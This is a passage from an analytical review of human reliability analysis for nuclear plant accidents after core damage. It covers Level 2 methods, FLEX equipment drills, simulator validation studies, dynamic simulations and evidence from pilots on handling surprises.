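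Boring and colleagues recommend written guidance for using SPAR-H in Level 2 assessments and suggest that the method may need a separate worksheet with its own ratings and multipliers. SPAR-H already has different worksheets for reactors at power and reactors that are shut down. They would use HORAAM mainly to sharpen the definitions of SPAR-H's factors, which is sensible because HORAAM's factors have more support than its numbers. *Modification of the SPAR-H Method to Support HRA for Level 2 PSA*, a 2016 follow-up by St. Germain, Boring and colleagues from the Idaho laboratory and the regulator, still describes current methods as not ideal for this work.

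### How much detail is possible?

Many Level 2 models contain actions as broad as "start high-pressure feed", and experts assign each one a probability without breaking it into tasks. Raganelli and Kirwan explain that analysts work this way because they can't break an action into tasks unless someone knows what it will involve, and after core damage the choice of pump, the route to it and the state of the valves all depend on damage that nobody can predict.

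However, a single broad number does not show the causes of failure. If experts give "start high-pressure feed" a failure probability of 0.3, the plant's owner cannot tell whether the problem is a missing gauge, a slow decision or a valve that nobody can reach. Better instruments or training would not change the number unless the experts chose to revise it. Records are also often poor, so later analysts may not learn why the experts chose a value.

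Raganelli and Kirwan suggest writing a few detailed accident stories that cover the range of what might happen, including what the operators would see and which equipment they would have. Analysts could then break down the tasks in each story and apply ordinary HRA techniques. This would reveal causes, but not how likely each story is. An owner could also fix every problem in the chosen stories and still be unprepared for a different accident.

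Even a perfect story would not show how people react. Raganelli and Kirwan use "burden" for the emotional strain of dealing with deaths or making an irreversible decision. Most HRA techniques base their stress factor on workload and time pressure rather than this strain. Experts cannot easily fill the gap, because hardly any have been through such an accident. Their estimates may be little more than opinion, and two panels could differ widely. Raganelli and Kirwan answer the question in their title with a tentative yes, but they describe the results as largely educated guesses.

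The newer Korean work takes an intermediate approach, in which an analyst can divide the decision into steps without knowing the details of the field work. This is possible even though the accident is unpredictable, because the guideline is written down and the center's staff will go through the same stages whichever pump they use.

### The Korean survey and a newer method

Revised Korean legislation requires plant owners to submit accident management programmes and to meet numerical safety goals. For example, the total frequency of accidents that release more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 must be less than one in a million per year. To calculate that frequency, an owner has to make assumptions about what people do after core damage.

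Park, Jeon and colleagues surveyed 14 Korean specialists from six organisations, including the regulator, the plant owner and a research institute. The specialists proposed 39 problems in HRA, merged them into 19, and rated each from 1 to 3 for urgency and for importance. Five reached the threshold of 5.4 out of 6:

| Problem | Score |
|---|---|
| A method for mobile equipment | 5.7 |
| A method for external events | 5.6 |
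| A method for digital control rooms | 5.5 |
| A method for severe accident guidelines | 5.5 |
| A technical basis for K-HRA, Korea's standard method | 5.4 |

The ratings partly reflect a regulatory deadline. The survey defined an important problem as one directly related to safety or to an operating licence, and plants had to submit their risk results by June 2019. This may explain why the specialists wanted methods more than data. Collecting data on human performance in severe accidents scored only 4.7, although any new method would need such data. A method for accidents involving several reactors scored 4.4, but the survey's report singles it out as increasingly important.

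The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has since developed SAM-L2HRA, a method for these guidelines. Kim and colleagues present its groundwork in the first of two papers, and the second, published in August 2025, covers the full method and an application. The analyst estimates the chance that the teams run out of time, the chance of error at each step of the guideline, and the chance that the center decides to act at all.

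For that last part, the analyst uses a decision tree with four factors:

- how likely the strategy is to cause harm
- how hard it is to assess that harm
- whether the teams can reduce it
- how much the measures to reduce it complicate the decision.

This addresses the difficulty of defining failure, since a decision to wait no longer counts as an error. The developers also had five experienced people work through the guidelines on paper for two accidents. For some strategies, after a reading crossed its limit, the participants watched the trend and acted only when they saw a real need. An analyst who measures response time from when the reading crosses the limit would count that caution as a delay.

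SAM-L2HRA assigns a failure probability of 1 if the teams lose all means of communication. Kim and colleagues chose this value because nobody has tested how well the guidelines work under those conditions. But the assumption has the same problem as giving FLEX no credit. At Fukushima, a field team without a working phone still opened a vent valve by hand. The assumption could also lead an owner to overlook simple preparations for sending messages on foot.

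Despite SAM-L2HRA, the choice of method is still open elsewhere. In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compared HRA methods while developing a new combined Level 1 and 2 model at the Swiss plant Gösgen.

### Accidents that last for days

British analysts had to consider long accidents before Fukushima because gas-cooled reactors heat up slowly, and some of their accidents develop over as much as a day. Most HRA techniques of the 1990s covered periods from 30 seconds to two or three hours, so a project called DORRET examined 78 relevant incidents, selected from more than 5,400, and described how operators recover from a worsening situation. Operators have to notice that they need to act, think of possible actions, understand the complications, decide, organise the work, and check whether it succeeded.

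NARA, the method EDF Energy uses for portable equipment, includes factors developed from this project for analysing long accidents. They cover information, the scenario, guidance, stress and teamwork. The time ratings run from 2 to 24 hours, and the quality of shift handover becomes a concern in accidents longer than six hours. Raganelli and Kirwan think these factors could be adapted for Level 2. However, the ratings stop well short of the 70 hours that Unit 2's cooling pump ran at Fukushima.

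A shift change can help or harm. People arriving with fresh eyes may notice an error that the previous shift has stopped questioning. The Korean specialists found that K-HRA gives no credit for this and thought it should. But the new shift may also miss something that the old one knew. With invented figures, suppose the probability of an existing error is 0.1 and the new shift catches half of such errors, which leaves 0.05. If the handover itself causes a failure one time in twenty, the total is

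1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975,

and almost all of the benefit has gone. Nor, after Daiichi, can an analyst assume that a relief shift will arrive.

HORAAM has no factor for fatigue, although SPAR-H does have a fitness-for-duty factor. In HORAAM's tree, a longer decision time and the arrival of the national crisis team both count in the team's favour, but there is no penalty if people have been awake for 30 hours. Radiation dose also builds up. A worker who receives 25 millisieverts on each trip reaches the emergency limit of 100 after four trips. The limit covers all the worker's jobs, so the dose received while opening a vent valve reduces the dose allowed for connecting a hose the next day.

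Dose is therefore one source of dependency between actions hours apart. Analysts often assume less dependency when the actions are far apart in time and different people perform them. After core damage, a different team takes over the decisions and has a chance to correct an earlier misunderstanding. But it may rely on the same faulty gauge that misled the control room. Stress from an earlier failure can also carry over. In 2014, Raganelli and Kirwan knew of no explicit model of dependency between actions before and after core damage.

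This dependency is easy to miss in a Level 2 model because analysts, to keep the work manageable, group accidents that leave the plant in a similar physical state. One group might include accidents in which a pump broke despite the crew's efforts and others in which the crew misread the water level and never started the pump. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two are equally common and that the probability of failing to inject water later is 0.2 in the first case but 0.8 in the second, because people still believe the wrong reading. The correct average for the group is 0.5. An analyst who considers only the broken pump will use 0.2 and underestimate the probability by a factor of 2.5. Splitting the group according to what the crew did earlier would solve this but make the model larger.

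Errors made after core damage can also be corrected, since the guidelines require the center to check whether a strategy is working. SAM-L2HRA credits this check if the necessary information is available. The analyst must reassess the instruments for that moment, because a gauge that worked when the center made its decision may have failed by the time of the check. The method leaves out the last stage of each guideline, in which staff watch for long-term side effects and respond to them. Kim and colleagues attribute this omission to current Level 2 models, which cannot yet represent those effects in enough detail.

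## Can drills and simulation supply the missing data?

As of 2018 nobody had used FLEX equipment in a real emergency, so the direct evidence on how well people handle it came from training, tests and plants' own timed trials of their plans. Researchers have also tested HRA predictions against crew performance in control-room simulators and built computer models of crews working outdoors.

### How plants timed their plans

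NEI's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016) describes how plants should check time-sensitive actions, which the crew must finish by a set time for the strategy to work. NEI asks for stronger evidence for actions that start sooner after the event.

| Level | Actions covered | Accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Time-sensitive, started within 6 hours | Timed simulator exercises, walkthroughs or demonstrations, or earlier timed records; judgment for part of the action only |
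| B | Time-sensitive, started between 6 and 24 hours | Any of the above, walkthroughs with estimated times, or a review of the procedure around a table |
| C | Other tasks that need a lot of labour or coordination | Judgment is enough |

In a walkthrough, staff go to each location and talk through or act out the steps without having to operate plant equipment. The plant compares the time they take with the time available. In NEI's example timeline, the batteries run out after eight hours and the team starts restoring power to the chargers by hour six, which leaves two hours to finish. If the walkthrough takes 80 minutes (an invented figure), the margin is 40 minutes.

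Plants may time the parts of a job separately, out of order and in normal working conditions, and then add up the times. NEI also requires a final review of the whole strategy to make sure that the plan does not assign the same person or vehicle to two tasks at once and leaves some margin for darkness, bad weather and debris. A drill does not have to include real debris, but according to a proposed answer in the industry's 2012 *FLEX Guidance Inquiry Form*, it should "simulate or otherwise account for" the removal work. In the example, the team would use up its whole margin if it worked at two thirds of its normal speed. At Daiichi, a pump check that normally took ten minutes took more than an hour.

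A successful validation shows that the job is feasible: the hose reaches, the connectors fit, and the assigned workers can finish in time under the conditions of the trial. This is useful because a plan with a wrong connector would fail every time. But an analyst cannot calculate a failure rate from it. If a trial goes badly, the plant changes the plan and tries again before the final review, then keeps the successful version in its programme documents. Counting only those versions would leave out the failed trials.

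### What twenty successes prove

Suppose that a plant did keep every result, and that its crews connected the generator 20 times without a failure. The highest failure probability compatible with this record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p at which 20 straight successes would still happen one time in twenty:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The true failure probability could therefore be about 0.14. The record would be equally consistent with the expert panel's estimate of 0.088 for this task on a calm day and with a claim of 0.001.

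| Successes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 59 | 0.05 |
| 299 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

If one of the 20 attempts had failed, the limit would be 0.22. All these figures assume independent attempts, but 20 attempts by the same team in one week are not independent. The limits also apply only to the conditions of the trials. The expert panel judged that a flood would double or triple most error probabilities for hands-on work. Applying that judgment would raise a limit of 0.14 to 0.28 or 0.42.

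One plant will never reach 299 attempts, but the industry could. If each of the 99 US plants in Linthicum and Powell's equipment data had recorded three attempts at the same task and none had failed, the upper limit on the failure probability would be 0.01. That limit would apply to the average across plants with different equipment and training, so it would provide little information about the worst of them.

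Plants can learn more from the times than from the number of successes. Suppose that the 20 attempts took 80 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and that crews have 120 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, the chance of finishing late is about 0.004. A count of 20 successes could not establish a probability that low. But the analyst has to assume a shape for the slow end of the distribution, where there are no observations, and the plant needs several timings to estimate the spread. NEI asks for extra trials with other staff when an early action is complex, has little margin or could defeat the strategy, but it sets no minimum number.

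### Predictions tested against simulator crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, tested HRA predictions of control-room performance against 14 licensed crews, who worked through accidents in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the results using various methods. Neither the analysts nor the group assessing their predictions knew how the crews had done, and the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

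Each crew faced two accidents, each in a simple and a complicated version. One was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam system. In the simple version, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged steam generator in time. In the complicated version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews failed to do this in time.

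Seven failures in 14 attempts is strong evidence against a low estimate. If the true failure probability were 0.1, seven or more failures would occur in only about one in 5,500 such experiments. Fourteen successes are much less informative, because they are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.19. Simulator experiments of this size can therefore show that an estimate for a hard task is much too low, but they cannot confirm a low estimate for an easy task.

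Different methods predicted widely different probabilities for the same event, even though the analysts had detailed descriptions and strict definitions. Some estimates for the hardest tasks were too optimistic. The analysts often ranked the tasks in the wrong order or gave very different tasks nearly the same probability. A common reason was that they paid too little attention to how crews think while following a procedure. In the other accident, a loss of feedwater, false level readings hid the signal to start emergency cooling, and some crews were too absorbed in restoring the feedwater to notice.

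No method was consistently cautious either. The NRC notes that this matters to regulators who use a method for screening because they assume it always gives high values. On dependency, though, the usual approach was too pessimistic. Most analysts used THERP's dependency model and expected a first failure to make the next one much more likely, but every crew that started the emergency cooling too late by the study's first definition still started it before core damage. This supports American operators' 2021 complaint that THERP overstates dependency in a control room.

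The international study could not easily separate the effect of a method from that of the people using it, because only one method had more than one team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) assigned each of four methods, including SPAR-H and the Cause-Based Decision Tree, to at least two of nine teams. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in the simulator and interview its trainers. Four crews then worked through three scenarios, though a simulator fault stopped one crew from completing one of them.

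The teams still disagreed significantly, but less than in the international study, and most of them ranked the tasks roughly in order of difficulty. The visits may have helped, although some analysts had also taken part in the earlier study and most knew its results. Some of the agreement was superficial, because in several cases two teams using the same method gave similar probabilities for different reasons. For instance, one team expected a wrong diagnosis and the other a mistake in carrying out the response, so their advice could lead a plant to different improvements, such as better procedures for diagnosis or relabeled controls. Cooper and Franklin trace the IDHEAS methods to the weaknesses that NRC staff identified in these two studies.

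Neither study validates an estimate for towing a generator through a flood. The crews worked indoors, with procedures and training designed for the kind of accident they faced, and did not have to drive, lift, connect a hose or wait for a relief shift. The NRC considers the international results valid mainly for control-room actions before core damage, but expects the general findings to matter more widely. That seems right, because if analysts misjudge tasks their methods were designed for, they have no reason to expect better results outdoors. But they cannot use the size and direction of their errors in the simulator studies to correct an estimate for a portable pump.

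The decision to declare an ELAP is an exception, because crews make it in the control room. Researchers could run the calm-day scenario with many crews and withhold the repair estimate for the diesel generator, since crews might not have one in a real fault. That would test the panel's figure of 0.31 more directly than ordinary training does.

### Simulating the clock

A static risk model gives each human action one error probability. In a dynamic simulation, a computer plays out the accident many times, and early events in a run affect what can happen later. The Idaho FLEX model in which the response finished late in most runs uses EMRALD (Event Modeling Risk Assessment using Linked Diagrams). Its diagrams show states, such as "installing the generator", and the events that move the plant from one state to the next.

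In each run, the program randomly draws separate times for declaring the ELAP, clearing debris, and deciding on and carrying out each deployment. It also randomly determines whether the crew makes an error and whether equipment breaks down. If the total time exceeds the deadline, the run counts as a failure, even if the crew did the work well. The table gives the inputs that Park and colleagues used and the failures recorded in 100,000 runs.

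| Action | Average time needed (min) | Deadline (min) | Error probability | Runs lost to error | Runs lost to lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the generator | 195 | 240 | 0.05 | 4,977 | 19,189 |
| Deploy the pump | 195 | 240 | 0.05 | 3,785 | 12,380 |
| Refill the water tank | 1,265 | 1,320 | 0.06 | 3,543 | 25,892 |

A static calculation with the same three error probabilities and no allowance for lateness gives a failure probability of

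1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.94) = 0.15,

against about 0.70 in the simulation. The difference is large enough to change a decision about whether a strategy is worth relying on. It also comes almost entirely from the assumed spread in the times, a standard deviation of half the average.

An analyst can check this without a simulation. The time term in IDHEAS-ECA, applied to the generator with independent, normally distributed times, gives these results:

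| Standard deviation of each step, as a share of its average | Chance that the generator is late |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.0004 |
| 20 per cent | 0.05 |
| 30 per cent | 0.13 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 |

The last value is somewhat higher than the simulated 0.19, probably because Park and colleagues also set a minimum and maximum for each time. Timed drills could show which row is most accurate for normal conditions, which may be their most useful contribution to such a model.

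Refilling the water tank accounts for the most late finishes, and the assumption is harder to defend for this task. Crews start refilling after 1,200 minutes on average, so the same rule gives this wait a standard deviation of 600 minutes, but the deadline stays at 1,320 minutes in every run. If the crew starts late because the tank is emptying slowly, the deadline should be later too, and many of the 25,892 failures would disappear.

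Other inputs make the crew more likely to succeed. The ELAP declaration and debris removal are assumed always to succeed. The declaration takes five minutes on average, whereas the expert panel put the chance of missing a one-hour deadline at 0.19 to 0.31. The decision in the control room accounts for 96 per cent of the error probability for deploying the generator or the pump, and 80 per cent of that for refilling the tank. The outdoor work of deploying the generator has an error probability of only 0.002, whereas the panel's estimates for transporting and connecting one on a calm day combine to 0.14, 70 times higher.

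### Simulating people in a flood

EMRALD models how long crews take to do tasks, but not where the crews are. *Integrated Human Reliability Analysis (I-HRA) Methodology for External Control Room Scenarios* (Albati, Bui and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that also tracks location. It is agent-based, so each person, machine, task and hazard is a separate object with its own properties and rules. If one person has two jobs, that person's fatigue can affect both, so the simulation can represent some causes of dependency directly.

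In an example by Albati and colleagues, a dam breaks near a nuclear plant and causes a blackout. Two field operators, one for a portable pump and one for a generator, must each walk to the store, then prepare, move and install their machine. Both machines must be in place within eight hours. A hydraulic model calculates how deep the water is at each place and time. Another part of the program finds each operator a route and slows them down according to the depth, and nobody can move through more than one metre of water. For preparing and installing the equipment, the error probabilities come from IDHEAS-ECA and the times come from earlier tests with operators.

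When the equipment starts in a distant building, the average failure probability is 0.831, but the results cluster around two values. In many floods the water stays too deep for too long and failure is certain. In shallower floods the failure probability is around 0.35, mostly because of human error. If these were the only two outcomes, about three quarters of the simulated floods would be impassable. In some runs, however, the water falls below a metre partway through, so the operators can start moving but have less time left.

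Storing the equipment in the building where the crew will use it lowers the average to 0.466. This is still above the 0.35 found in shallow floods, even though the crew no longer has to move equipment between buildings, and Albati and colleagues do not explain why. They also calculated the effect on the plant's core damage frequency.

| Case | Core damage frequency per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
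| No FLEX equipment | 2.10 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Equipment in a distant building | 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5% |
| Equipment where the crew needs it | 1.73 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.4% |

Dividing either reduction by the corresponding chance of success gives 0.33, so even a crew that never failed would reduce the frequency by only about a third. The rest of the risk comes from accidents in which FLEX has no role in the model.

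The comparison between the two storage places is more useful than either probability, because many of the doubtful assumptions, including the one-metre limit, affect both cases. The expert panel's flood scenario had water one to three feet deep, which the simulated operators could cross, but EDF Energy does not claim that staff can wade through floodwater at all. Under EDF Energy's rule, more of the simulated floods would be impassable, and the case for moving the equipment would probably be stronger.

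A newer model also deals with blocked routes but does not trace people's movements across a site in this way. *Application of Phoenix Human Reliability Analysis Methodology to Model External Operation* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, ESREL 2025) analyses a blackout after an earthquake, in which crews bring in vehicles carrying generators. Phoenix combines three kinds of diagram. An event sequence diagram shows the order in which events can happen, fault trees break each failure into its possible causes, and a Bayesian network links the conditions to one another and to the chance of error.

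The network lets an analyst carry uncertainty about the site through to the result. With invented figures, suppose that the road is blocked in 30 per cent of earthquakes, and that crews fail to bring up the vehicle half the time when it is blocked and one time in ten when it is open. The overall failure probability is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

If a new access road makes a blockage half as likely, the figure falls to 0.16. Someone still has to supply the 0.5 and the 0.1, and a realistic network needs such values for many combinations of conditions.

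### Does simulation reduce the uncertainty?

The argument for simulation is that older methods leave the analyst to guess how time, place and damage interact, while a computer can calculate it. This is true for some of the problem. For example, a hydraulic model can calculate the depth of water on a road from the shape of the land and the size of the flood, which is a better guide than a rating of "poor accessibility". But the inputs for human performance still come mostly from the same sources that the older methods used.

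| Input | EMRALD model | I-HRA flood model |
|---|---|---|
| Average task times | Earlier research and FLEX literature | Operator tests for preparation and installation; a formula for movement |
| Spread in the times | Assumed to be half the average | Operator tests, where available |
| Error probabilities | SPAR-H, with observations from Korean stress tests | IDHEAS-ECA |
| Hazard | An hour of debris clearance on average, always successful | Calculated flood depth, with a chosen limit of one metre |
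| Time available | Fixed for each action | Fixed at eight hours |

The operator tests are the closest to measurements in the table. They come from NEI 16-06, NEI's 2016 guidance on crediting FLEX. If staff did them in normal working conditions, as NEI allows for validation, the times do not reflect any effect a flood would have on people's hands, eyesight and concentration.

HUNTER, another Idaho simulation tool, follows the same pattern. *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022) says that it began as a version of SPAR-H that automatically calculated the effects of the performance shaping factors. A simulated crew that makes errors at SPAR-H's rate cannot provide independent evidence that the rate is right.

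A large number of runs can hide how much a simulation depends on its assumptions. With 100,000 runs, the sampling error in EMRALD's failure probability of 0.70 is about ±0.003 at 95 per cent confidence. But changing the assumed spread from 50 to 20 per cent would alter the chance of a late generator by a factor of five. More runs would reduce only the sampling error, which is already negligible.

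Simulation reduces uncertainty about the consequences of a set of assumptions and can identify which assumptions matter most, which is a good reason to run one before planning a drill. A drill for the EMRALD case would first measure how much the times vary between crews, and one for the flood case would first measure how deep the water can be before people can no longer move a pump.

The industry records some operating experience in a database, and NEI's *FLEX Workshop* in August 2025 reviewed both the database and recent experience. Reports of problems can show what goes wrong, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of attempts. Plants would therefore have to log every deployment, including the uneventful ones, with the time taken, the errors that crews corrected, the weather, and how long ago each person had last trained. Unannounced drills using whoever is on shift would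 give a better sample than demonstrations by people who have just practised.

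## Can an error probability be given for a situation nobody foresaw?

An analyst can estimate an error probability for an event that would surprise the crew, but only if the analyst can describe the event, because the probability must apply to a particular task and context. How hard the estimate is to make also depends on whether the crew already knows what to do.

| Action and scenario | Example | What analysts have done |
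|---|---|---|
| Known action, known scenario | Starting an installed pump by following an emergency procedure | Applied THERP, SPAR-H and similar methods, and tested some predictions in simulators |
| Known action, unfamiliar scenario | Connecting a FLEX generator in a flood unlike any the crew has seen | Asked the NRC's expert panel and applied IDHEAS-ECA |
| Improvised action | Powering a dead gauge with car batteries, as at Fukushima | Mostly described it afterwards, with few probabilities estimated in advance |

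FLEX turned much of the work that crews once had to improvise into planned actions. Crews at Fukushima improvised by injecting water with a fire engine, but a US plant now has a portable pump, planned connection points and written guidelines. The event itself may still be unfamiliar to everyone on shift. Xing and colleagues report that the NRC's panel considered both of its scenarios unfamiliar, even the blackout on a calm day, because crews had not trained for that combination of failures.

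Staff still have to improvise some actions. The panel noted that FLEX guidelines cannot be as prescriptive as emergency procedures because their writers do not know what the event will damage. If a flood arrives from an unexpected direction, staff may have to use a route or connection point that the guideline does not name and nobody has tested. There was also no procedure for restoring equipment if offsite power returned after a deep load shed, and the panel thought none could cover every situation.

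For an improvised action, an analyst has to estimate more than the chance of a mistake:

P(success) = P(someone thinks of it in time) × P(it can work) × P(the crew carries it out)

If these chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 (invented figures), the action succeeds about one time in five. The methods used for FLEX mainly address the last one. If each of the other two could be between 0.2 and 0.9, the action's chance of success could be from 0.03 to 0.57, even if 0.7 is exact.

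### When a familiar emergency looks different

Airline pilots provide some of the clearest evidence on known actions in unfamiliar scenarios. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator, an experiment the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarises in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 responded correctly to emergencies in the form pilots practise in training. When the same emergencies occurred in situations that differed from the usual exercises, pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

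A perfect record for 18 pilots would put the failure probability below 0.15, at 95 per cent confidence, but only for the rehearsed form of the emergency. Geven attributes the difference to recognition, a skill that predictable drills do not teach. This resembles the panel's concern about declaring an ELAP on a calm day, when operators may know every step of the response and still not realise that it applies.

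*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, a study of trainees' performance and stress, cites a fatal example. In 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the control column when the aircraft stalled unexpectedly, although recovery requires lowering the nose.

Figures from one kind of failure can also misrepresent another. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, performance figures for the decision to continue or abandon a take-off come mainly from engine failures. A tyre that bursts at high speed can produce sensations pilots have never experienced. Similarly, an error rate from drills with an intact access road may not apply when the road is gone.

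Training can reduce the problem, at least for surprises related to what people have practised. TU Delft's *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies* reports a simulator experiment in which Annemarie Landman found that pilots had more difficulty responding to unexpected emergencies. Another experiment at Delft compared two ways of training 20 airline pilots to handle engine and rudder failures in a light aircraft. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and practised it repeatedly. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures, varied the wind and timing, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

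The pilots who trained unpredictably took longer to identify the failures during practice but performed better in a surprise test in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder became much less effective. The two groups did not differ significantly in a separate test, with a faulty airspeed indicator, that did not draw on the practised skills. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that practising one set of surprises prepares people for every other kind.

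To get a failure rate from such experiments, researchers need a threshold for failure. In a startle-training experiment described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 20 airline crews flew each of two scenarios. In one, ice blocked the airspeed sensors at high altitude and the automatic flight system disconnected, much as in the loss of Air France Flight 447. The researchers graded crews from 1 (lost the aircraft) to 5, and a 3 met the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard for airline pilots. An analyst could count any grade below 3 as a failure. If half the crews failed a scenario, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure probability would run from 0.27 to 0.73, which is wide but would rule out a claim of 0.01.

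Such experiments probably understate the effect of surprise, because people who enter a simulator for a study have some reason to expect trouble, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift. In a study for EASA, the European aviation safety agency, for example, the 40 KLM pilots who tried a technique for managing startle were volunteers.

### The panel's dispute over unfamiliarity

The NRC's panel disagreed about whether unfamiliarity should be a separate factor in an error probability. The project team had defined five levels.

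| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | The scenario is familiar and develops predictably |
| Low impact | The work site is unfamiliar, equipment fails unexpectedly, or people have to unlearn a habit |
| Moderate impact | The event develops unpredictably, or feedback comes too late to correct a decision |
| High impact | The type of event is knowable, but this one differs from what people expect |
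| Extremely high impact | The event is unknowable, people have no mental model of it, and they need new strategies |

One expert wanted to delete the factor. The expert argued that nobody could quantify it if it covered unknowable events, "because we don't know what we don't know", and that the factors for training and stress already included knowable problems, such as never having practised a scenario.

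The first half of this argument is only partly right, because an event can be unknown to the crew or to the analyst. Casner and his colleagues planned the events that surprised the pilots. Researchers can measure performance in such scenarios and compare it with performance in the practised form, but they cannot do this for events that they have not imagined themselves.

The experiments also suggest that unfamiliarity is more than a lack of training. Pilots could do everything the emergency required in the usual exercise, and they struggled when only its presentation changed. The expert could reply that their training had been too narrow, and this is a fair point, since the panel's training factor already included inexperience with the type of event. An analyst who rates both factors may count one weakness twice. The worked example of connecting a generator with IDHEAS-ECA shows how much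 this matters:

| What the analyst counts against the crew | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Infrequent training | 0.036 |
| An unfamiliar scenario | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.45 |

All three rows could describe the same crew. Before using 0.45, an analyst should be able to identify something strange about the scenario other than the crew's long gap since training, such as a flood that leaves an unfamiliar route as the only way to the generator.

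It is harder to say whether unfamiliarity duplicates stress. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes an attempt to separate them, using rare or puzzling events to cause surprise and sudden, loud or threatening ones to cause startle. A puzzling instrument fault, for example, can surprise a pilot without a bang or immediate danger. But *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* calls for further research to remove the ambiguity in how researchers measure these reactions. Even if unfamiliarity and stress are different, an analyst may not be able to tell how much each contributes to an error rate.

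Moving unfamiliarity into the stress factor would not solve the problem. According to Xing and colleagues, one panel member thought that high stress made operators more likely to err, while another thought it had a negligible effect on experienced crews. The second panel member's estimate would then take almost no account of unfamiliarity. Deleting the unfamiliarity factor without adjusting another has the same result, because unfamiliarity then has no effect on the calculated probability.

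The panel never resolved the dispute. The project team dropped a factor only if all the experts considered it irrelevant. The panel also did not produce a probability for each level.

The expert's objection is strongest against the highest level. The events grouped under "no mental model" may have nothing in common except that people lack one. In one event, turning the nearest valve might be enough, while in another no available action could work. A single value, such as the 0.35 in IDHEAS-ECA for extremely rare scenarios, cannot represent both. The lower levels are more defensible because an analyst can describe how the scenario differs from practice, and someone can test the difference in a drill.

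### Scenarios missing from the model

A risk model adds up the scenarios that analysts have listed. If scenario i occurs with frequency fᵢ and the human action fails with probability pᵢ, the total frequency of core damage is

F = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ + R,

where R is the contribution from everything the analysts left out. (The equation ignores equipment failures.) A better estimate of p₁ improves the first term but provides no information about R.

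The invented blackout has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year and an error probability of 0.1, so it contributes 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk. If R is really 8 × 10⁻⁶, the true total is 10 × 10⁻⁶. Better training that halves the error probability would cut the calculated risk by half, to 1 × 10⁻⁶, but the true total by only a tenth, to 9 × 10⁻⁶. The training is still worthwhile, and the model calculates its effect on blackouts correctly. But the calculated total is far too low because it omits R, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

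A complex system has too many possible states to list. Twenty components that each either work or fail already have more than a million combinations. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022), Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue that if-then checklists cannot cover all the possible states of a modern aircraft. They expect surprises to become rarer and less alike as automation improves, a concern that also applies when an AI system returns control to a person.

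Analysts can make R smaller by looking harder for scenarios. The National Research Council wants them to use existing methods to search for the conditions that challenged people in real accidents. They can then give each scenario they find its own probability. But as EDF Energy's analysts found with storms and floods, there is always a worse event to consider.

The analyst could also use a bounding value by assuming that people always fail in the missing scenarios. The error probability is then 1, which cannot be too low, but R equals the frequency of those scenarios, which is still unknown. For a scenario on the list, the assumption does give an upper limit, but with the drawbacks of zero credit.

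Broad scenario classes can cover more unforeseen events because they need not specify a cause. The US rule that requires FLEX specifies only what the plant has lost, so a strategy designed to meet it may work after an event that nobody imagined. However, a class defined by loss of AC power would not by itself include the battery failures at Units 1 and 2 of Fukushima Daiichi. A single error probability for a whole class can also mislead because it averages over very different situations, as the flood simulation did with passable and impassable floods.

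Wide distributions are an honest way to show ignorance, but using them in a risk model can still lower the calculated risk. For restoring equipment after a load shed, the panel treated every error probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. If an analyst used that average for the generator in the blackout example, the calculated core damage frequency would fall by half, even though the analyst claimed to know nothing about the crew's chances.

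Adding a second unknown backup makes matters worse. If the two probabilities are independent, the average chance that both backups fail is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the same unknown probability p applies to both, the average is

∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3.

Either way, the modelled risk falls sharply without any evidence that either backup works. An analyst can report the result at p = 1 as well as the average, so that a decision does not depend on this unsupported credit.

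A plant can also keep equipment for its protective value without putting a number on that value. The panel valued FLEX this way, as defence in depth (an extra layer of protection in case others fail), because a plant that has lost its other options has to try something. EDF Energy takes a similar position on unknown hazards.

This is the best reply to incompleteness, because a pump can help in an event that is missing from the model. But it gives little guidance on how much to spend. Almost any extra pump adds some defence in depth, and without an estimate of its benefit, a plant cannot compare it with a higher flood wall or more training. Using the equipment can also have drawbacks in an emergency, such as taking people away from repairs to a diesel generator.

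### Improvisation as a source of success

Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others who developed resilience engineering object to the missing scenarios and also to methods that look only for errors. They argue that such methods miss how people keep complex systems working by adapting to conditions that designers did not expect. The National Research Council, which cites Hollnagel, also complains that analysts too often treat people as the "weak link".

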